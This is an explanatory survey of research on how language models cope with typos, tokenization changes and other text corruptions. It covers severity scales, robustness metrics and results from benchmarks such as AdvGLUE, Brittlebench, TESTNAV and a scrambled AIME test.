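Correctly spelled words also split, so such a split is not damage in itself. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), for example, "Ostriches" becomes O, str, ich and es, and "bury" becomes b and ury. But the researchers found a few cases where a model performed better after they replaced such a word with a synonym that stayed whole.

A tester can change how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, Chinese exam questions one character at a time, and its score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2. Chinese words are often one or two characters long, so this is a milder change than spelling out English words letter by letter. Still, the result suggests that splitting text into more tokens need not do much harm by itself, and that a typo may do more of its damage by removing or altering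 information. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) is designed to compare the two effects, with separate settings for how many tokens are split differently and how many contain typos.

The choice of tokenizer still matters. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same design, starting values and mixture of training text, each with a different tokenizer. They tested the models on simple questions in five languages and on altered versions written by native speakers. Two models with unusual tokenizers were substantially more robust than those with standard ones. One of them uses the ByT5 tokenizer, which reads text as single bytes, so a wrong letter changes one small token and leaves the rest of the word unchanged.

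The ByT5 model did this with less training text. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the model using the tokenizer from Google's Gemma-2, whose tokens are longer. These models have only about one billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

### One question at five severities

The invented example below starts with the question "A box held 15 eggs. 4 did not break. How many broke?", whose answer is 11. Each severity keeps the earlier errors and adds one. The token splits are illustrative and do not come from a particular tokenizer. The clean question has 15 tokens, one for each word, number and punctuation mark.

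| Severity | Text | New error | Tokens | Answer to the text as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A box held 15 eggs. 4 did not berak. How many broke? | "break" becomes ber, ak | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | A box held 15 eggs. 4 did not berak. How many brkoe? | "broke" becomes br, ko, e | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | A box hled 15 eggs. 4 did not berak. How many brkoe? | "held" becomes h, led | 19 | 11 |
| 4 | A box hled 16 eggs. 4 did not berak. How many brkoe? | "15" becomes "16", still one token | 19 | 12 |
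| 5 | A box hled 16 eggs. 4 did berak. How many brkoe? | "not" disappears | 18 | 4 |

The three swaps move six of the question's 52 characters and add four tokens, but a reader can still work out that 11 eggs broke. The wrong digit changes one character and adds no tokens, but it changes the answer to 12. Dropping "not" also changes the answer, and it lowers the token count. You therefore can't tell from the share of altered characters or the number of extra tokens whether the question's meaning has changed.

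A model that answers 12 at severity 4 has read the text correctly but gets no credit, because the saved answer is still 11. A model that answers 11 is marked correct, though it may have memorized the original question from its training data. Image corruptions seldom cause this problem, since a corruption such as fog can hide a beagle but doesn't turn it into a clear picture of a basset.

Benchmark builders can prevent some of these changes. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* puts typos only in tokens that contain letters, which protects numbers written in digits. On the standard question sets GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams), it also leaves the general instructions and answer-format markers unchanged, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from a damaged instruction about how to reply. Protecting the word "not" would still require a separate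 rule.

### Severity scales for text

Most builders define severity by a number of errors or a probability, because both are easy to program. (The FineWeb10B-C paper describes its five levels only as increasing in intensity and leaves the exact strengths to code that the researchers plan to release.) Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, use a severity α between 0 and 1 to set the probability of damaging each word:

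$$p(\alpha)=\alpha\,p_{\max}$$

For each selected word, the program drops the word, swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, or inserts or deletes something at random. If *p*_max were 0.5, a severity α of 0.2 would damage one word in ten on average. The same α damages a different share of words under another *p*_max, so readers can compare severities across two studies only if both publish *p*_max.

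The effect of a given probability also depends on the length of the text. At a probability of one in ten per word, the 12-word egg question gets 1.2 errors on average and has a 28% chance of getting none, while a 200-word review gets about 20. Fixing the number of errors instead corrupts a larger share of shorter texts, since one error affects a twelfth of the words in the question but only one word in 200 in the review.

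*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* applies the probability to tokens instead of words. Tokenizers split text differently, so the same setting can damage different parts of a question for different models. Saving one set of damaged texts and using it for every model avoids this.

A scale of perceived damage would require data from people. Hu et al. and Xu et al. measured how image corruptions affect human accuracy, and the builder of a text benchmark could ask people to answer the damaged questions. Severity 3 could then mean, for example, that people's accuracy falls by five percentage points, whatever the type of error or the length of the text.

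### Graded noise as a check on model judges

Khomiakov and Frellsen use their severity scale to test language models as judges, meaning models that label or grade material in place of people. If the material gets steadily noisier, a judge that relies on it should get steadily less accurate. They measure accuracy five times at each noise level and fit a straight line:

$$\mathcal{P}_{k,r}=\beta_0+\beta_1 n_k+\epsilon_{k,r}$$

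Here 𝒫 is the accuracy at noise level *k* in repetition *r*, *n* is the strength of the noise, β₀ is the expected accuracy without noise, β₁ is the slope, and ε is the remaining variation. The judge passes if the slope is significantly below zero.

GPT-5-mini, given 20 worked examples in each prompt, passed on all four sets of texts. According to the fitted lines, its accuracy from no noise to full severity fell by about 21 percentage points on IMDB film reviews, 37 on financial news, 41 on Yelp reviews and 42 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that accuracy fell least on IMDB because it has only two labels, so guessing still gets half of them right, while Yelp has five. But SST-2 also has two labels and had the steepest slope. Length may better explain the difference between IMDB and SST-2, since a full review usually contains several statements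 of opinion and a single sentence may contain only one.

When the inputs were tables of numbers instead of texts, accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. Khomiakov and Frellsen warn that when accuracy doesn't fall, the judge may be relying on memorised or accidental clues. As support, they report that median accuracy in a test on clean data was 61.8% for the tasks without a decline and 69.1% for the others. That difference may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points.

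On a corruption benchmark, a flat line is the best possible result, but here it counts against the model. The correct interpretation depends on whether the noise removed information the model needed. A judge that still rates a review correctly after one letter is swapped is robust, but one that does so after most of the words are gone must be using something else. Saxena and colleagues ran their questions without images to address the same ambiguity. Noise can also change a review's correct label. Dropping a word may turn "not good" into "good", so even a perfect judge would seem to get worse.

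### Checking the meaning with human votes

The most thorough human check on altered text comes from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of attacks presented in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes rating sentiment and recognising duplicate questions. The typo method looks for the words that most affect a model's answer and misspells them, for example by turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". Other methods replace words with near-synonyms, rearrange sentences or add distracting text.

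The researchers filtered the results in several steps:

1. They generated attacks against three models and kept only the examples that fooled all three.
2. They discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For attacks on whole sentences, they kept the versions that an automatic measure rated closest to the originals.
3. They asked five people to label the examples, and kept those on which at least four people agreed with the original label.

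Only about 10% of the generated examples received the required four matching votes. The rest had changed in meaning or misled the people labelling them. The final test set has 4,978 examples, 933 of them with typos.

This nine-in-ten rejection rate may not apply to random typing errors. The attack methods search for changes that alter a model's answer, and an easy way to do that is to alter the meaning of the question. A program that makes random typos does not select for such changes. Nearly all the altered prompts in Romanou and colleagues' check kept the crucial information, but most of those changes were milder and the criterion was different. The rate for a particular corruption test could lie anywhere between these two results, so its builder has to measure it.

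Spoiled items lower a model's score. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of the sentences produced by an automatic method may keep their correct label. On such a test, a model that understood every sentence would score 65.5%, and a researcher could mistake the missing 34.5 points for a lack of robustness.

AdvGLUE's scores are a poor guide to how models handle everyday noise, because the benchmark includes examples chosen for fooling models. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, averaged 93.2 on the original tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. The benchmark's voting procedure is more useful for corruption tests than its scores. People need to check the test files only once, since the files never change. But 1,000 questions with four types of error at five severities make 20,000 items, which would take 100,000 votes if five people checked each one. Protecting numbers and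 negations by rule and checking only a sample at each severity, with the closest checks at the highest, would require fewer votes.

### Corruption Error for text

A text version of the Corruption Error can use Hendrycks and Dietterich's formulas unchanged if each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a baseline model gets 40% of clean questions wrong and a newer model gets 10% wrong. Their error rates when letters are swapped, also invented, are as follows:

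| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 42% | 45% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 250 |
| Newer model | 11% | 12% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 75 |

The newer model's Corruption Error is 75 ÷ 250 = 0.30, or 30. The relative score compares how far each model's error rises above its clean level. Summed over the five severities, the rise is 75 − 5 × 10 = 25 points for the newer model and 250 − 5 × 40 = 50 points for the baseline, so the score is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.50, or 50. The next table adds two other corruptions, with errors averaged over the five severities.

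| Corruption | Baseline error | Newer model's error | Corruption Error | Relative Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 50% | 15% | 30 | 50 |
| Missing letters | 60% | 21% | 35 | 55 |
| Random capitals | 42% | 13% | 31 | 150 |
| Average | 51% | 16% | 32 | 85 |

Random capitals hardly affect either model, but they raise the newer model's relative average from about 53 to 85. The newer model's error rises by three points, and dividing that by the baseline's rise of only two points gives a high relative score. If the baseline's error under random capitals had by chance been 39.8%, just below its clean error, the newer model's relative score on them would have been −1,500. ImageNet-C has a mild form of this problem with brightness and JPEG compression. The problem is likely to be worse in text, where some changes, such as an extra space, may have almost no effect.

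### Choosing a baseline model

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) allows any baseline in the formula, but the choice can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows.

| Model | Error with swapped letters | Error with missing letters | Average score with baseline A | Average score with baseline B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 40% | 80% | 100 | – |
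| Baseline B | 60% | 50% | – | 100 |
| Model P | 20% | 40% | 50 | 57 |
| Model Q | 30% | 28% | 55 | 53 |

Model P scores better than model Q when their errors are divided by baseline A's, but worse when they are divided by baseline B's. Baseline A makes so many errors on text with missing letters that dividing by them hides P's weakness on such text.

Image researchers avoid this disagreement by all using AlexNet's published errors, which *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reprints. Text has no equivalent of AlexNet. A language model from 2018 might get every free-form question wrong, clean or corrupted, and the relative score would then require dividing by zero. A model from 2026 might make so few errors that small differences would look very large. A baseline therefore needs a moderate error rate. It also needs published weights, because a company can withdraw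 or change a model that it offers only online.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the baseline and publish accuracy on clean text next to accuracy for each corruption and severity. Readers can then calculate any ratio they want. A benchmark that covers several tasks with different measures, such as BLEU and accuracy, would still need a way to put them on one scale.

### Free-form answers and repeated runs

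An image classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, but a language model can answer the egg question with "11", "eleven" or "Eleven of the eggs broke", or it can ask whether "hled" means "held". A program that accepts only "11" would mark two correct answers wrong. If misspelled questions lead a model to reply in longer sentences, its score will fall under this grading even though its arithmetic is no worse.

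Khomiakov and Frellsen check each reply against a required format, ask again up to three times if it doesn't fit, and record the answer as missing if it still doesn't. How a benchmark scores missing answers can affect its result. If a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and gives ten unreadable replies, its accuracy is 72% when those replies count as errors and 80% when they are excluded. Excluding them would hide part of the damage if unreadable replies become more common as severity rises. It is safer to count them as errors and report how many there were.

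Another language model can grade free-form answers, but it makes errors too. It should at least get the clean question and the saved answer, so that the corruption can't affect the grading as well.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. In Khomiakov and Frellsen's test on clean tables of numbers, accuracy across five repetitions had a median standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points on the tasks that were sensitive to noise. At that rate, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so an apparent two-point loss from typos could easily be due to chance. The datasets had fewer than 1,600 examples, and accuracy would usually vary less on a larger test set.

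Repeating the run with the same files shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the scores depend on where the typos fall. To measure that, a builder can generate and save several damaged versions of each question, then compare the scores between versions. Perplexity avoids random answers and awkward formats because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities, but it can't show whether the model would still answer the question correctly.

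### Corruptions that models have already read

A language model trained on web text has already seen many typing errors, just as an image model trained on web images has already seen blur. Very common errors can also affect the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web data with many cases of "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it than one built from carefully edited text. The model may then treat "teh" as little more than another spelling of "the".

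The FineWeb10B-C models had also trained on web text, so the benchmark's typos probably resemble errors in their training data. As with blur, good scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar corruption. The benchmark also covers only one family of corruption, whereas ImageNet-C includes noise, blur, weather and compression.

A text counterpart to LAION-C would need changes that are rare on the web but easy for people to read. Altıntaş and colleagues include some candidates, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter or writing words in circled letters. All the models they tested struggled with this unusual Unicode formatting. Their test also includes changes that are ordinary for some users but absent from most English tests, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s".

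They also found that noise did more harm in the other four languages than in English. But English made up 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, compared with 15 billion for each of the others, so the gap may partly reflect the amount of training text in each language. Their method of training near-identical models could also help measure the effect of exposure to misspellings. A researcher could train two models on the same web text, correcting the spelling for one of them, and test both on typos.

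### Several corruptions at once

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, but a message typed on a phone may have a wrong letter, no punctuation and an odd abbreviation all at once. Testing every combination soon requires many test runs. With four corruptions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 settings, of which 20 use a single corruption and 1,275 use two or more.

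Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, search these combinations for settings that harm the model a lot while changing the input little. They describe a setting θ by the level of each corruption. In their notation, ψ is the model's score, 𝒟 is the clean test set and 𝒯_θ is the corrupted one. The harm is the loss in score:

$$\delta(\theta)=\max\big(\psi(\mathcal{D})-\psi(\mathcal{T}_\theta),\,0\big)$$

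A separate score, called fidelity, measures how closely the corrupted inputs resemble the originals. For text, Arif and colleagues calculate it with either chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, or BERT-F1, which compares a language model's internal representations of the two texts.

A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose that setting A lowers the model's score by 10 points at a fidelity of 0.95, B lowers it by 20 points at 0.90, and C lowers it by 15 points at 0.80. C is not on the front, because B lowers the score more and changes the text less. A and B are both on the front, because B lowers the score more than A but also changes the text more.

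TESTNAV starts with 110 random settings and tests the model on each. It then makes new settings by mixing and slightly altering existing ones, tests those, and keeps the ones closest to the front. It breaks ties in favor of the settings least like the others. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

To check the search, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 settings on four benchmarks: one for images, one for recognising duplicate questions and two for writing computer code. On the three text and code benchmarks, 5 of the 57 settings on the fronts were single corruptions when fidelity was measured with chrF, and 12 of 59 with BERT-F1. Testing one corruption at a time would therefore have missed most of the best trade-offs. But single corruptions are only 1.5% of all settings, so they are on the fronts much more often than expected by chance and are still a sensible place to start.

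A combination can be on the front without its corruptions making each other worse. If typos alone lower a model's score by 4 points and synonyms alone lower it by 5, a joint loss of 9 is just the sum. A joint loss of 15 would mean that typos do more damage when the wording is also unfamiliar. Someone who had tested each corruption separately could predict the first result but not the second. The counts from the fronts don't distinguish these cases, so a benchmark should publish the separate losses next to the joint one.

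The search is less convincing for text than for images. TESTNAV found the image front faster than the rival methods. On the three text and code benchmarks, however, a simpler genetic search did better than TESTNAV on two with chrF. With BERT-F1, a greedy search, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring setting, did better on all three. The models were also small and old, such as RoBERTa for the duplicate questions.

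The fidelity measures are a bigger concern, because they can miss a change in meaning. Changing "15 eggs" to "16 eggs" alters one character in 52, so chrF would score the two questions as almost identical, although the answer has changed. A search for high harm and high fidelity will tend to favour such edits, much as the attack methods behind AdvGLUE did. For the duplicate questions, one of the four corruptions replaces words with synonyms, which could make two matching questions differ in meaning.

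TESTNAV also chooses its settings based on the results of the model under test, so each model could end up with a different test. A builder who wants comparable scores could run the search on a few development models, have people check the combinations it finds, and save the resulting texts to test every later model.

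## What language models do with corrupted prompts, 2022 to 2026

Stanford University's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) made robustness one of its standard scores for prompted language models. It added typing errors, changed capitals and made other small edits to test questions, then scored each question by the model's worst result across all versions. This is stricter than averaging the results, as ImageNet-C does. If a model answered each of five versions correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Models that were more accurate on clean questions generally also had higher robustness scores.

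*PromptRobust* (2023) altered the instructions instead of the questions. It used adversarial attacks to find misspellings, synonyms and extra sentences that made a model worse at following an instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive". The models of the time did badly, but the scores measure adversarial robustness, because the attacks used the model's answers to select edits.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed the layout of prompts (capitals, spaces and separators) but not the wording. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. A low score on a corrupted prompt can therefore come from an unfamiliar layout rather than from words the model couldn't read.

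### Typing errors, quotation marks and paraphrases

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. Some changes were severe, such as giving each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, or each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. Another change put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt.

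The table gives average accuracy on clean questions, without worked examples in the prompt, and how many percentage points it rose or fell under five of the changes. The last column shows the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Small words deleted | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −4.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
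| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −8.3 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −5.1 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −5.9 | −1.2 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −7.0 | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −6.2 | −9.4 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered the score of every model tested by four to ten points, and larger models lost only slightly fewer points than small ones from the same family. Romanou and colleagues checked the meaning of the questions and found that nearly all were still answerable.

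Adding quotation marks to questions halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, even though it removed nothing from them. The study's headline figure of about 21% comes from that loss. The loss looks more like the sensitivity to prompt layout that Sclar and colleagues found than an inability to process the text.

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier when it rewords them, by replacing unusual phrasing with standard phrasing. The small losses are therefore weak evidence that models can handle the different ways people word a question.

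GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under each of ten changes, including a space next to a comma, a request to adopt a persona and a complete rewording. Such similar losses from such different changes may have little to do with the text, and may instead come from something like a difference in how the model formatted its answers. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B on clean prompts. When they resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so a few of the tests may account for most of the loss.

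Two changes together usually did more harm than one. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45 points, and reversing the order of the changes could alter a pair's effect.

The largest losses were on HumanEval, a test in which models complete short computer programs. Damaging words in the prompts cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mostly because the model copied the damage into its code. For example, it wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number", and the code failed to run. A person who copied the damaged name would fail too, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model understood the task.

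In Brittlebench, stray characters around the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.1% to 20.5%. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured 95.6% for the same model on clean questions. Brittlebench's grading program was therefore probably missing many correct answers even on clean prompts, and some of the drop may come from answers that the program could no longer find.

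### Changes in rankings and answers

A single change altered Brittlebench's rankings of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though the size of the effect varied. One swap between neighbouring models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Typos gave an average correlation of 0.82, equivalent to about three such swaps, while quotation marks gave 0.67 and line breaks 0.63. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average for typos to 0.95. Some of the swaps may be due to chance, since models with nearly equal scores can easily change order in a single run.

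Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of its prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{between versions of a question}}$$

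The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between versions of the same question. For example, if a model answers one question correctly in all four of its versions and another in only two of four, the questions' averages are 1 and 0.5, and the variance between them is 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.25, which averages 0.125. The total variance is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, so brittleness is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or 67%.

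Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the variation for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A high share can come from guessing rather than from confusion caused by the changes. For a model that guessed at random, the share would be close to 100%, because its answers would vary between versions and no question would be easier than another. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was more than half. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that many models have reached similar competence on the test, but guessing on hard questions would have the same effect.

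### Split words and diverted attention

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, looked for the cause of such losses inside four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used 1,000 questions from each of four tests and repeated the experiment with three random samples. One program replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, another swapped two adjacent characters, and a third inserted fillers such as "um". The table gives accuracy with 10% of words affected, averaged here over the four models.

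| Test | Clean | Wrong key | Swap | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Fillers lengthen a prompt but leave its words intact, so length alone can't explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues propose that the unusual tokens in a misspelled word draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the question. For each token it processes, the model assigns attention weights, which add up to 1, to the tokens it can refer to, and it takes more information from those with higher weights. With swaps in 30% of words, the damaged tokens received 53% of the weight in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

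The study's controlled comparison only weakly supports the claim about splitting. On 500 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with harmless padding, and 64.2% with wrong keys that added the same number of tokens as the padding. The two-point gap between padding and wrong keys could easily be chance, and the model scored 68.2% with swaps, higher than with padding. Both kinds of error also lowered its score far less than in the main experiment, where it scored 51.8% with wrong keys and 42.0% with swaps at the same stated severity.

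The larger statistical analysis is more persuasive. It covers 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Greater splitting was associated with higher odds of a wrong answer on the corrupted question, even after adjusting for the number of added tokens.

To test the role of attention, Zhu and colleagues first reduced the weight on tokens with unusual internal values. Accuracy fell by up to 31 points on GSM8K, whereas it should have risen if those tokens were only distractions. The model evidently needs the damaged pieces to identify the original word.

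They then gave the models the attention weights from the clean question, the tokens from the clean question, or both, while the rest of the computation ran on the damaged one. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{restored}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy. A value of 100% means full recovery, and a negative value means the change lowered accuracy. Each result uses 100 GSM8K questions.

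| Restored from the clean question | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Tokens | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |

Llama-3.1-8B had lost 34 points, so a 71% recovery is about 24 points. The percentages for Qwen3.5-9B are extreme because it had lost only 14 points. All the estimates are imprecise. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, the 95% interval for restoring both is 9% to 79%.

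Clean attention weights did harm because they directed the model to the right place in the question, where the tokens were wrong. The two kinds of damage are therefore linked, but that doesn't show that diverted attention is the main cause of wrong answers. The largest losses were on GSM8K, although less attention shifted there than on BoolQ. In another experiment, swaps in an irrelevant sentence also diverted attention but lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 21.0 points for damage of the same length to the relevant part of the problem.

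The number of words a corruption splits into pieces doesn't reliably predict the loss of accuracy either. Imitated scanning errors split more words than swaps did, but with 10% of words affected, Llama-3.3-70B got 91% of GSM8K questions right, compared with 79% for swaps and 95% for clean text. Zhu and colleagues think this is because scanning errors produce pieces that were in the model's training data.

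### When a swap changes a number

GSM8K was the only test on which swaps did much more harm than wrong keys. A likely reason is that its questions depend on numbers. If a swap turns "15 eggs" into "51 eggs", the question is still clear but has a different answer.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which one of the small models had solved the clean problem. Swaps caused a wrong answer in 77% of the cases where they hit a number and 33% of those where they did not. Whether a swap hit a number had a significant effect in their analysis, but the share of damaged tokens and the amount of diverted attention did not.

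They interpret this as the loss of evidence that the model can't find elsewhere in the question. That is true, but changing a number usually changes the correct answer too, in which case reading the question better wouldn't help the model.

The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' small test of commercial models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o (2024) got 90 of 100 clean GSM8K questions right but only 70 after swaps in 10% of words. If a typical question has three numbers with at least two digits, the chance that the program picks at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so changed numbers could account for the whole loss. They can't explain all of the study's results, because the small models also failed often when the numbers were intact, and because PIQA and HellaSwag rely much less on numbers.

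Changed numbers also limit repair, because a spell checker does not flag a valid number such as "51". Zhu and colleagues restored accuracy to its clean level by putting back the exact clean tokens, but that requires the original text. Without it, their best detector found damaged words fairly well, but the correction step restored the right word only 67 to 70% of the time and produced no significant gain in any of eight tests. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to repair the text itself recovered half of the loss from wrong keys on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the same request lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question was about.

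### How models recover damaged words

Words are easier to recover than numbers because the rest of the sentence usually shows which word belongs there. Scrambling a word's inner letters can make it indistinguishable from another word, as with "form" and "from", but Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that such cases are rare. Of about 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, 1,372 have the same first and last letters as another word and the same inner letters in a different order.

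Sperduti and Moreo then blanked out these words in 2.6 million sentences and had BERT, a 2018 language model, choose between the possible originals. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. This task was easier than reading fully scrambled text, though, because the other words in each sentence were intact. Always choosing the more common word might also have scored well.

Zhuo and colleagues studied much heavier damage. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a language model, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one. The question still looks normal to a person, but the model receives single letters separated by noise.

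Qwen3-30B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.6% on clean text to 57.5% with one invisible character after each letter and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three.

Zhuo and colleagues also split the questions into single characters without adding any noise. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 13 points. Splitting words can therefore explain part of what Zhu and colleagues saw in models of that size, but by itself it does little harm to larger models.

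Misleading tokens seem to be worse than small ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after every character, accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters into tokens that belonged to neither the question nor the noise. Forcing the tokenizer to keep every character separate removed the anomaly. This is a cleaner test than the comparison with padding because it changed the tokens without changing the text.

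Models can also repair a question by writing a clean copy before they solve it. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode off, tried this in 67% of its answers when one invisible character followed each letter.

| What the model wrote first | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| A copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

The model answered correctly more often when it copied the question accurately, but an inaccurate copy was no better than none. Easier questions may be easier both to copy and to solve, so we can't tell from the table whether copying caused the correct answers. The researchers got much stronger evidence that copying helps by telling the model to remove the noise first, which raised accuracy from 43% to 66%, and to 79% with one worked example.

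The model wrote these copies a whole word at a time, even after an example that spelled the words out letter by letter, so it wasn't skipping every second character. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that it had already recovered most of the words while processing the prompt. They found that some parts of the attention mechanism focus mainly on the real letters, and that the model's internal representations of clean and noisy questions are fairly similar in most layers. They call this an initial test of the idea, and similar representations alone don't show how the model recovers a word.

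### Reversible scrambling and refusals

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 fixed transformations to the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition with 30 problems a year. The transformations scramble the problems without losing any information.

| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
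| Substituted words | Adding "not not" before words and numbers; replacing words with defined opposites; wrapping words in defined symbols |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternating their lines, words or characters |
| Reversed order | Reversing the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word |
| Text laid out in a grid | A zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, or rows or columns read in alternating directions |

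For every transformation except "not not", the prompt includes an explanation of the transformation and an instruction to undo it before solving the problem. The test therefore measures whether a model can follow a decoding rule and still do the mathematics, which is a different skill from reading text with accidental typos. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test with people.

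The study sampled eight answers per problem from each of three commercial models and 16 from each of five open-weight ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia. (The paper's abstract gives the largest average loss as 54%.) Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on some layouts, scoring 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran down the columns.

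Some of the open-weight models' failed answers were very long. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. Golikov and colleagues stopped every answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so a few of these attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

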